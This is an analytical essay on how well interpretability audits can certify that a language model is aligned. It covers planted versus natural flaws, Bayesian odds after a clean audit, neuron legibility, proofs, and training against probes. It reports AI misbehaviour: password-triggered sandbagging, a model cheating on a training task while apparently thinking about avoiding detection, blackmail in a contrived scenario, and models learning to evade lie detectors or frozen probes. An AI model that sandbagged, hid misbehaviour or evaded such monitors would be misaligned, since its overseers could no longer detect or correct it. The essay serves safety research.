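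The training method matters even when models behave alike. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They produced 61 models using seven training methods for each quirk, and adjusted the training until nearly all the versions showed the quirk at about the same rate, within 6 percentage points.

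Auditors usually test their tools on models fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples after the rest of training. To plant quirks more realistically, Szablewski and colleagues repeated a stage of the model's original training with some of the data changed to fit the quirk. These models were nearly always among the two hardest to read, both with activation oracles and with steering. They also trained 95 usable "students" on the outputs of the quirky models. Activation oracles led an investigator to the quirk in 41.1% of cases for the quirky models, but only 16.3% for the students.

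One possible reason is that the readable traces of narrow fine-tuning partly reflect the style of the training examples, which tend to read unnaturally when researchers write them to instil a quirk. A student model that learns the quirk from another model's ordinary answers doesn't pick up that style. If this is right, some published successes on model organisms come from detecting the fine-tuning data rather than the flaw, and benchmarks that include such models inflate a tool's score.

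Other faults in how the test models are built lower a tool's score. When Wang and colleagues examined the *Pando* models that had learned only to answer yes or no, they found damage that the original tests had missed. Some of these models wrote nothing when asked for a reason. The models' general chat ability was 86% of the original model's. The researchers retrained 80 of them from the same starting model to follow the same rules, this time using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and much of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. *Pando*'s poor result for that tool may therefore reflect damage to the models as well as the tool's own limits.

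The two lines of work disagree about how realistic training affects the detection of quirks. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, more realistic training usually hid a quirk better. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 models from the same collection and found that the logit lens revealed quirks more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Their medical models gave mixed results. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models with better chat ability. Nobody yet knows whether to adjust a benchmark score up or down to correct for unrealistic training.

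Planting a flaw also skips some of the steps by which it would arise naturally. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about when to do it, and a monitor had no such reasoning to find. A model that came to sandbag by itself might be easier to catch because a monitor could find that reasoning. It might also be harder to catch if it adapted to attempts to draw out its abilities, which Cedar and Oak were not trained to do. Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find because the training signal is more diffuse, but they have not tested this. Their tools also worked best when they could compare the model with a version from before the quirk, and such a version may not exist for a flaw that arose early in training.

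Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a tool on models built in many different ways, including models trained on other models' outputs, which are inexpensive to make and difficult to test. They also recommend that researchers make the flaws equally strong across models and report how strong they are. To build each model better, Wang and colleagues recommend training it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then checking that it has kept its general abilities and still writes and reasons like the original. Most existing benchmarks use only a few construction methods, and their makers have seldom measured whether the models still chat as well as the originals.

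### Flaws that nobody planted

Researchers have no answer key for flaws that arise in ordinary training, so they can report cases but not success rates. In the best-documented case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder on five such conversations and found references to the eventual language well before the model wrote any of it. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's real first language was, for example, Russian. The word "vodka" in one prompt seemed a likely cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The idea about first languages led them to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had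 not.

The faulty data is good independent support for the reading. But anyone who saw the outputs already knew something was wrong, so this case is evidence that the tool can help explain a fault, and much weaker evidence that it would have found one. The same limit applies to an incident in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. Descriptions of its activations suggested it was thinking about how to avoid detection, but the researchers were already examining a case of cheating.

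Black-box methods have found unplanted behaviours too. One of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in tests. In Claude 4 it also found unplanted ones, including a "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic later described in its system card, the report it publishes on a model's tests and risks.

Researchers have also looked inside models for properties that nobody planted and that no behaviour had pointed to. The clearest example is unstated evaluation awareness, a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. Nobody can check directly what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the tool's descriptions varied as expected. The descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding actions and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but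 in less than 1% of real conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic also reduced these signs. These results make it unlikely that the tool produces such descriptions at random, but they do not settle whether the model believed that it was being tested, because descriptions that merely picked up the artificial style of the prompts would follow the same pattern.

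## How much a clean result proves

A clean result means that the auditors found nothing worrying. How much it should raise their confidence in the model depends on how often the same audit would find nothing worrying in a flawed model, and they can calculate the increase with Bayes' rule.

### What a pass does to the odds

Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model is seriously misaligned. Let s be the test's sensitivity, the share of flawed models that it flags, and let f be its false-positive rate. After a pass, the probability of misalignment is

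P(misaligned | pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top line counts flawed models that slip through, and the bottom line counts everything that passes.

Suppose p = 10%, s = 80% and f = 5%, and the developers test 1,000 models. The test catches 80 of the 100 flawed models and passes the other 20. It also passes 855 of the 900 sound ones. So 20 of the 875 models that pass are flawed, or about 2.3%, which is well below the original 10%. But if the developers have overestimated their test and it catches only 30% of flawed models, then 70 of the 925 that pass are flawed. That is about 7.6%, so a pass is only weak evidence that a model is sound.

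A flag would be stronger evidence than a pass. With the original numbers, 80 of the 125 flagged models are flawed, so a flag raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 64%. This fits Nanda's view that finding a problem is stronger evidence than finding none, though that isn't true of every test. A test that caught 99% of flawed models but also flagged half of all sound ones would be informative when it passed a model and nearly useless when it flagged one. With current tools, a pass is mostly the less informative result. In Anthropic's hidden-objective game, the best auditor without access to the training data succeeded in at most 15% of attempts, and a pass from a test with that sensitivity would lower the probability of a flaw only from 10% to 9%.

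The table gives the chance of misalignment after a pass, with the false-positive rate still at 5%. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Chance before the test | Sensitivity 30% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 42% | 17% | 1.0% |

Two people can therefore accept the same test result, agree about how good the test is, and still disagree about whether to trust the model, because they started with different probabilities that it was aligned. Nobody has a track record to estimate that starting probability from, so I don't think this disagreement will go away soon.

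The sensitivity is usually uncertain too. Someone who thinks sensitivities of 80% and 30% are equally likely should average the two miss rates, 20% and 70%, which gives 45%. The chance of misalignment after a pass is then 5%.

### Showing that a test rarely misses

Suppose a developer wants a clean result to lower the chance of misalignment from 10%, as before, to 1 in 10,000. Solving the formula for s gives a sensitivity of about 99.91%, so the test can miss no more than about one in 1,170 flawed models.

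To show that a test is this good, the developer has to try it on flawed models. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/m, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For m = 0.0855%, that is about 3,500 flawed models. The test would have to catch all of them, and the developer would still have only 95% confidence that the miss rate is that low.

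*AuditBench*, one of the larger collections of flawed models, contains 56. If a future test caught all of them, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 5%, and a pass would lower a 10% chance of misalignment to about 0.6%. These estimates are optimistic because the 56 models share 14 hidden behaviours and a single base model. If a test that catches one version of a behaviour tends to catch the others, the number of independent trials is closer to 14, and a perfect record would only show that the miss rate is below about 19%.

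Making more models by the same recipe doesn't solve this. The test models have to be representative of the ways real training might go wrong, and nobody knows what a representative set would look like. A developer might reasonably think there is a small chance that the method does not work on naturally occurring misalignment. If that chance is 1% and the test is perfect otherwise, the overall miss rate is 1%, and a model that passes still has about 1 chance in 860 of being misaligned. More successes on planted flaws can't remove that doubt unless they also make it less likely that natural flaws differ from planted ones.

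### Combining tests

One way to reach high sensitivity is to combine several mediocre tests. If two tests each miss 20% of flawed models and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they fail on the same models, both miss 20%, and the second test has added nothing. In general, for two tests with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses,

P(both miss) = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

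With m = 20%, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 4% to 8.8%.

Five independent tests that each miss 20% of flawed models would together miss only 0.03%, which is better than the developer's target requires. They would also wrongly flag about 23% of sound models if each had a false-positive rate of 5%. But suppose that 2% of flawed models have a kind of flaw that none of the five can detect. The joint miss rate then can't fall below 2%, and a model that passes all five tests still has about a 0.3% chance of being misaligned, thirty times the target. Adding a sixth test with the same blind spot would hardly help.

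Different interpretability tools can miss the same flaws. Two probes trained on the same role-play examples may both have learned to detect fiction, and a probe and a sparse autoencoder that read the same layer will both miss something stored elsewhere. Behavioural and internal tests differ more from each other, and Nanda values interpretability partly because its errors should be less correlated with those of black-box methods. That seems right for a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test, since its activations may still show the recognition. It doesn't seem right for a model whose flaw stays dormant on every test prompt, because both kinds of test rely on those prompts. The only direct way to measure the overlap is to run the tests on the same flawed models and count how often they miss together.

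### How much of the computation anyone has explained

Auditors could also try to examine more of the model, because to conclude that it has no deceptive mechanism, they need to have looked everywhere one could be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what researchers understand about how they do it. It warns that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

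The simplest measure of coverage is reconstruction error, the part of an activation that an explanation leaves out. It is easy to compute but is only weak evidence of whether the missing part matters. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders, for example, did well on this measure while missing most of the true features.

A better test is to run the model on the explanation. Circuit tracing makes this possible, because it already swaps parts of the network for interpretable imitations. Anthropic researchers, in *Circuit Tracing*, call the resulting network a replacement model. If it performs worse than the original, the explanation has left out something that the model uses. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. They often report

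loss recovered = (L_removed − L_explained) / (L_removed − L_original)

where L_removed is the loss with the component deleted altogether.

An explanation's score can look good because it is measured against deleting the component, which can wreck the model. If the original loss is 2.0, deletion raises it to 12.0 and the explanation gives 2.5, the explanation recovers 95%. But for a language model, the difference between 2.0 and 2.5 is very large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed estimating how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. By that estimate, inserting a single state-of-the-art sparse autoencoder reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing circuits requires autoencoders at many layers, which could degrade the model further. Nanda agreed with the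 general point but replied that the scaling curves needed for this conversion are hard to get right.

The figures have improved since then, at least by some measures. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Goodfire, November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied individual neurons instead of autoencoder features. A neuron here is one unit inside a layer that outputs a single number. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

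A small rise in average loss can hide large effects on rare tokens. If the original loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If removing a mechanism raises the loss by 10 on one token in a million and changes nothing elsewhere, the average rises by only 0.00001. A rise of 0.058 could therefore include the removal of almost six thousand such mechanisms. Nobody has suggested that Qwen contains them, but the loss figure can't rule them out.

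Tigges and colleagues also tested how well their written descriptions of neurons predict the neurons' activity. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In a more demanding test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions. This undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. The result covers only strong activations, where neurons have most of their influence.

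### Running only the part that is understood

Nanda argued in a 2025 post that nobody can prove the absence of deception, because it is never clear how much of a model one has to understand. A reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and discarding the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. The stripped-down model might still be capable enough to do safety research or to oversee efforts to understand the remaining 0.1%.

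Under the proposal, the auditors only have to show that the explained part is useful. They no longer have to prove that the unexplained part is harmless, because it is gone.

One commenter accepted the principle but pointed out that it was far from being achieved, estimating that explanations had captured only about 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they covered. Another reply was that even the explained part might contain unexplained content. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction uses the exact strength of every active feature, while each label describes only roughly what its feature is about. If 50 features are active and the computation uses each strength to a precision of 8 bits, the reconstruction carries up to 400 bits that no label describes. A feature may also mean something slightly different from its label, and a very capable system might exploit the difference.

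A stricter definition of understanding could fix this, as that second commenter conceded. The replacement would have to run on activations predicted from the descriptions alone. The 73% result from Tigges and colleagues comes from a test of this kind. It is impressive for a single neuron, but the proposal requires doing this for every neuron at once, and small errors in one layer become faulty inputs to the next.

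Another worry was about the part that is understood. Knowing 99.9% of a large model might mean having a very long list of rules of thumb, each sensible on its own. Someone would still have to work out what they do in combination.

The alternative is to train a model to be understandable from the start. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Such models are extremely expensive to train, and the researchers doubt they will ever train a frontier model this way. They hope eventually to produce a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. Researchers could learn a good deal about cognition in general from such a model, but studying it would not show that the much larger model a company wants to release is aligned.

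### The argument over legible neurons

If Cammarata is right, coverage is much better than assumed in this exchange. The October essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

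Much of the difference comes from a new reading of neurons that seem to do several unrelated things. Cammarata argues that a neuron often develops during training by adding new responses that grow out of earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes an image-model neuron that responded to both cats and cars because it detected a V shape that they share.

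Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on how one defines a single job, and describes any one score as a rough guide. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, provided independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" both in questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of when this neuron fires did not mention John, so an auditor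 relying on it would have missed the neuron's simple effect.

The same digest collects some sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture.

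Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A neuron counts towards the 90% if someone can describe what it does. Hilton's figure is about how the model works, which also depends on how the neurons interact. Researchers could describe every neuron and still not know why a model hid a failed test from its user.

Researchers at Transluce, another AI research organisation, made a similar point in reply to Cammarata, saying that legible neurons were still not enough to understand complex behaviour. They study neurons themselves. Their earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), showed that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and introduced a method for tracing circuits through neurons.

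This objection is more serious for larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The number also rose in the other three families of conventional models, by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1. If auditors failed to understand 3% of 286,000 neurons, they would have more than 8,000 unexplained neurons for every token.

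The test also raises Goodfire's headline number, the share of active neurons that the pruning rule keeps, from 7.8% to about 18%. The higher figure counts a block of neurons that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left out of the pruning. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%, so the model is still fairly sparse. The post does not test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, but it describes a plan to examine that next.

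I find the case for legible neurons fairly persuasive, but I think its relevance to certification is limited. Good labels make it easier to search for a suspected mechanism, which should raise the search's sensitivity. But treating a failed search as evidence that the mechanism is absent requires knowing what the labelled parts do together.

### What a proof would need

A mathematical proof could in principle settle the matter without any estimate of sensitivity. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, made the first serious attempt to use an interpretation of a network to prove something about its behaviour. Their theorems have the form

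E[f(correct answer, model's answer)] ≥ b

The expectation is over a stated distribution of inputs, f scores each answer, and b is the guaranteed average score. In the experiments, f was accuracy and every input was equally likely.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single layer and a single attention head, the component that determines which earlier tokens the model draws information from. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but it is infeasible for longer inputs.

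To shorten the proof, the researchers used an explanation of how the models work. The attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. They proved that a model must get a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each containing at most three distinct numbers. A computer then checks only the simpler ones. The computation this proof requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, so they call it the cubic proof.

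Proofs that are shorter still rely on more of the explanation. The proof must assume the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the resulting tension between wanting a bound close to the true performance and wanting a proof that takes little compute. The table shows what happened when Gross and colleagues tried to reduce the compute their proofs required.

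| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Shorter than cubic, with a better way of bounding sums | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same without that improvement | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| One of the crudest variants | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than checking everything, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. It also works on longer lists, with guaranteed accuracy of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty. The computation took under two minutes, whereas checking every list of twenty numbers would have taken about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. These are good results, but they concern longer inputs to the same tiny kind of model.

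Proofs about larger models run into a problem that Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. When they replaced one matrix in the model with a simple approximation, the error was small. But that matrix is a product of several others, and when they approximated each of those separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. If each of 100 layers could enlarge an error by 10% in the worst case, a proof would have to allow for an error almost 14,000 times the original, even if the errors nearly always cancelled in practice. There may be no short explanation of why they cancel.

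Later work has extended the method, but still only to small models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The paper proposed a new explanation of these networks, which gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs than earlier explanations had, and argued that the earlier ones were incomplete. The method is therefore also useful for catching flawed explanations that sound convincing, because they can be identified by their poor bounds.

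Other work aims to prove less. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check claims about individual circuits, such as whether a given connection is necessary, within a declared set of inputs. It explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a mechanism found on one input persists for all inputs within a certain distance of that input. Its multi-layer proofs cover at most four layers, in a synthetic transformer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that work on proofs and on formal verification still uses small models because the techniques are hard to scale.

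AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, so the search for proofs may not remain the bottleneck. But finding a proof quickly does not help if every valid bound is loose. Somebody also has to state the theorem, and while the largest of four numbers has an exact definition, "does not deceive its users" and the range of situations a deployed model will encounter do not.

Even a strong theorem of this type would not rule out rare harmful behaviour, because it bounds an average. A model that behaves perfectly except on one input in 10,000 would still meet a guarantee of 99.99% good behaviour, even if that input were chosen for the harm the model can do there.

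### Situations that nobody tested

Auditors could explain everything a model did on every test prompt and still know little about what it would do on a new kind of prompt. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point in reply to Goodfire. Researchers began studying networks from the inside partly to anticipate how they would behave in unexpected situations, so results on familiar text are only part of what auditors need.

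Consider a neuron whose output is

z = max(0, a + b − 1)

Here a is 1 if the prompt names a particular company and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the model has permission to send money and 0 otherwise. z is 1 when both cues are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose that later layers make the model steal when z is 1. If the auditors test the two cues separately but never together, z is 0 in every recording. A second model without this neuron could produce the same activations on every test. Probes, autoencoders and written descriptions all take activations as input, so none of them could distinguish the two models from those recordings. The evidence is in the weights leading into and out of the neuron.

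Random testing is unlikely to hit such a combination. If it occurs in one conversation in a million, 100,000 test conversations have less than a 10% chance of including it. A billion conversations after release would include it about 1,000 times. Random testing is even less likely to hit a trigger that someone planted, since a password may never occur by accident. In the sandbagging game, one model's password was a change in indentation.

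A dormant flaw sometimes leaves traces on unrelated text, as narrow fine-tuning often does, but auditors can't count on finding them after more realistic training.

Auditors can also use the model's internals to look for untested situations. Tigges and colleagues used their neuron descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. An auditor who found a suspicious neuron could do the same to learn what activates it. This is the most promising way to use legible neurons to find triggers, but the auditor has to suspect the right neuron. The paper's appendix describes a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. An auditor relying on a label based on its usual behaviour would have no reason to try a storm warning. A trigger spread across many neurons would be even harder to guess.

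Another approach is to calculate the probability of a rare event from the weights, without waiting for the event to happen. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within about 10% by sampling takes around 100 million samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, Alignment Research Center, 2026) describes methods that run no samples through the network. They start with the distribution of possible inputs, summarise it by quantities such as averages and correlations, and calculate how each layer changes that summary. For a network of width n and a target error of ε, the best method takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

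The result is an estimate, not a guarantee. Gross and colleagues also suggested moving from guarantees to estimates to get past compounding errors. So far the method works on simple, untrained networks with random weights, and it becomes less efficient as networks get deeper. It also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs. Wu and colleagues used a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable formula for the prompts people will send to a language model.

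## What happens when test results feed back into training

Bayes' rule gives the right odds after a clean result only if the test had no influence on the model. A developer who gets a bad reading will usually change the model and test again, or choose another version. The sensitivity measured beforehand then no longer applies, because the model that finally passes was shaped partly by the test results.

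This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it. A school can raise exam marks by drilling pupils on past papers without teaching them more of the subject.

An internal test can stop being informative through training, repair or selection. In training, the test's score becomes part of the loss, and an algorithm adjusts the weights at every step to improve that score. In repair, people look at a bad reading, change something in the model or its data, and run the test again. In selection, a developer with several versions of a model keeps the one with the best reading, without changing any of them in response to the test.

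### Five rounds of repair

Suppose a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing a test of its internals. After each failure, the developer makes a repair that leaves the flaw in place but changes the test reading, so that each new attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing. The chance of failing five attempts in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of passing at least once is about 67%. A test that catches 80% of flawed models in one attempt therefore catches only about 33% of them if the developer can try five times.

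How much this matters depends on whether repairs work and on how much a reviewer knows about the earlier attempts. Each entry in the table is the chance that a model that passed is still misaligned. The table assumes, as before, a 10% chance of misalignment at the start and a 5% false-positive rate, and also that no repair damages an aligned model.

| What the reviewer knows | Repairs never work | Each repair has a 50% chance of working |
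| --- | --- | --- |
| It passed on the first attempt | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| It passed within five attempts | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| It failed four times and passed on the fifth | 99.9% | 16% |

The risk is so much higher in the bottom row because a sound model would rarely fail four times. A reviewer who knows only about the final pass would estimate the risk at 2.3% in every case.

A repair can leave the flaw in place. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that an obvious repair, removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data, often works surprisingly poorly. Some unwanted behaviours, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, came largely from the older "teacher" model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviour, but deleting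 the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the remaining data pass on the behaviour.

### Choosing the best-looking candidate

Selection can mislead even if the developer tests each model only once. Suppose a developer has ten candidates, and both their true alignment and the test's errors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one unit. The best of the ten readings will on average be about 2.2 units above the mean, but the model behind it will be only about 1.1 units better than the mean. The other half of the gap is test error. The developer will still get a better model on average than by picking at random, but the winning reading will tend to overstate how aligned that model is.

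A second test with independent errors would expose a candidate model that passed the first by luck. But selection will still favour candidates with flaws that neither test can detect. It can also favour such flaws over several years if a company keeps whichever training methods produce models that test well.

### Training against a probe

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen used probes as the only training signal to improve models' behavior. For harmlessness, they started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

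At each step the model wrote answers to a batch of prompts, and a probe gave every token's activation a score z, with positive scores meaning harmful or dishonest. Training then minimised the average of

max(0, 1 + z)

which is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A second term in the loss penalised the model for drifting from its original answers to ordinary requests. Harmlessness training took 50 steps and honesty training 30.

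The result depended on whether the probe stayed fixed. With a frozen probe, the probe loss went to zero, but the models' answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which measures how fully an answer provides the harmful help requested. This was true for both models and every type of probe.

Training can reduce a probe's loss to zero while leaving harmful and harmless text as far apart as before. Suppose harmful text scores +2 on the probe and harmless text scores −2. If training shifts all activations by 3 units against the probe's direction, the scores become −1 and −5. The loss on both is zero, but the gap is still 4, and the model may handle harmful requests just as it did before. The researchers saw this kind of shift in the Llama model's activations, where harmful and harmless answers stayed separable while the whole group moved across the probe's fixed boundary.

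In the other version, the researchers trained the probe further after every change to the model, using the same labelled texts but the model's current activations. A uniform shift in the activations then works only briefly, because the probe's boundary moves too. Harmful compliance fell substantially, while average scores on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following stayed close to the original. The probe's direction rotated by up to about 90°, so anyone still auditing these models with the original probe could have been reading a direction perpendicular to the useful one.

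The researchers tested honesty on 100 prompts from MASK, measuring how often the model avoided contradicting its stated belief under pressure. The rate rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe at each layer, to 0.70 with a set of 16 non-linear probes, and to 0.75 with a set of linear ones.

These honesty figures probably somewhat overstate the true improvement, because the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest MASK honesty among those that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. If none of 30 checkpoints had improved and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 0.57 on average. The reported gains are larger than this effect would produce, so luck alone is unlikely to explain them. For harmlessness, the researchers chose checkpoints on one set of prompts and ran later tests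 on another, which avoids the problem.

### Whether the property stayed detectable

Surprisingly, auditors could apparently still detect the property that the study's training had targeted. Linear probes trained from scratch on the finished models distinguished harmful from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For honesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original models. Harmfulness was just as detectable after training against frozen probes, so this did not depend on updating the probes during training.

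The detectability result has narrower implications for audits than those figures suggest. The main comparison tested the new probes on labelled text of the same kind as their training data. This is good evidence that the models still represent harmful and harmless text differently, but much weaker evidence that a probe would catch a trained model's own remaining lies. On MASK, where the study measured the gain in honesty, new probes scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. In one example, the trained Llama model answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe, and a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but the probe could equally be responding to the word itself.

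The harmlessness training also had side effects, because a probe's score does not specify what a good answer looks like. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They reinterpreted some requests as innocent, as with the bomb recipe, and answered others with text that looked like compliance but had no usable content. A large share of the replies, especially Mistral's, were repetitive or broken. After the honesty training, by contrast, Qwen's answers stayed coherent, and it began to challenge false premises, such as the claim that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed.

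One advantage of the lack of refusals was that removing the direction responsible for refusal had little effect on the harmfulness of the models trained against updated probes. Their harmfulness scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, while ordinary Llama 3's rose from 0.09 to 0.76. The models were small and trained for at most 50 steps, and the study leaves open whether the results would survive stronger optimisation.

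### Lie detectors in preference training

A detector can also influence training through the labels. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers, one labeled as better than the other. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help decide which answer to label as better. Some of the resulting models became honest, and others learned to evade the detector.

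The September probe study summarises this work and a later study on deception probes. According to that summary, the outcome depends on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and the strength of regularisation (here, a penalty for moving away from the original model).

Suppose people prefer a flattering lie to a dull truth unless the detector flags the lie. If the detector catches 80% of such lies, training on these labels discourages the lies it catches and rewards the other 20%. A model that learns to tell only the lies the detector misses will get a perfect score from it while still lying. A better detector leaves fewer such lies to learn, and stronger regularisation penalises the model more for moving towards them. The model has more chances to find a lie the detector misses if the algorithm has it write new answers during training than if it learns from a fixed set of pairs.

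Cundy and Gleave also examined their detector by hand on one example. They concluded that it depended mainly on whether the answer was true and worked well beyond its training data, but that it relied partly on accidental cues, which are the part that training can exploit.

### The dispute over training on internals

The best-known objection to training a model with interpretability methods takes its name from *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a March 2025 essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He argues that developers should train on what a model produces and reserve the methods they use to examine its reasoning for detecting misbehaviour. If they penalise "bad thoughts" that a detector finds, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses, and the developers lose the tool when they need it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*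 agrees that the technique deserves its bad reputation, but defends it under certain conditions. It quotes an earlier version of the objection from 2022, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned ones that are harder to detect.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Nanda argues that it would be a clear mistake not to research whether using internals to train frontier models would do more good than harm. He does not know the answer, but he thinks such training could plausibly help a great deal. He finds the taboo against this research odd, since he, FAR.AI and fellows at Anthropic have all worked on the subject. He also sees little immediate danger, because building such methods into the leading laboratories' training systems would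 take a lot of work.

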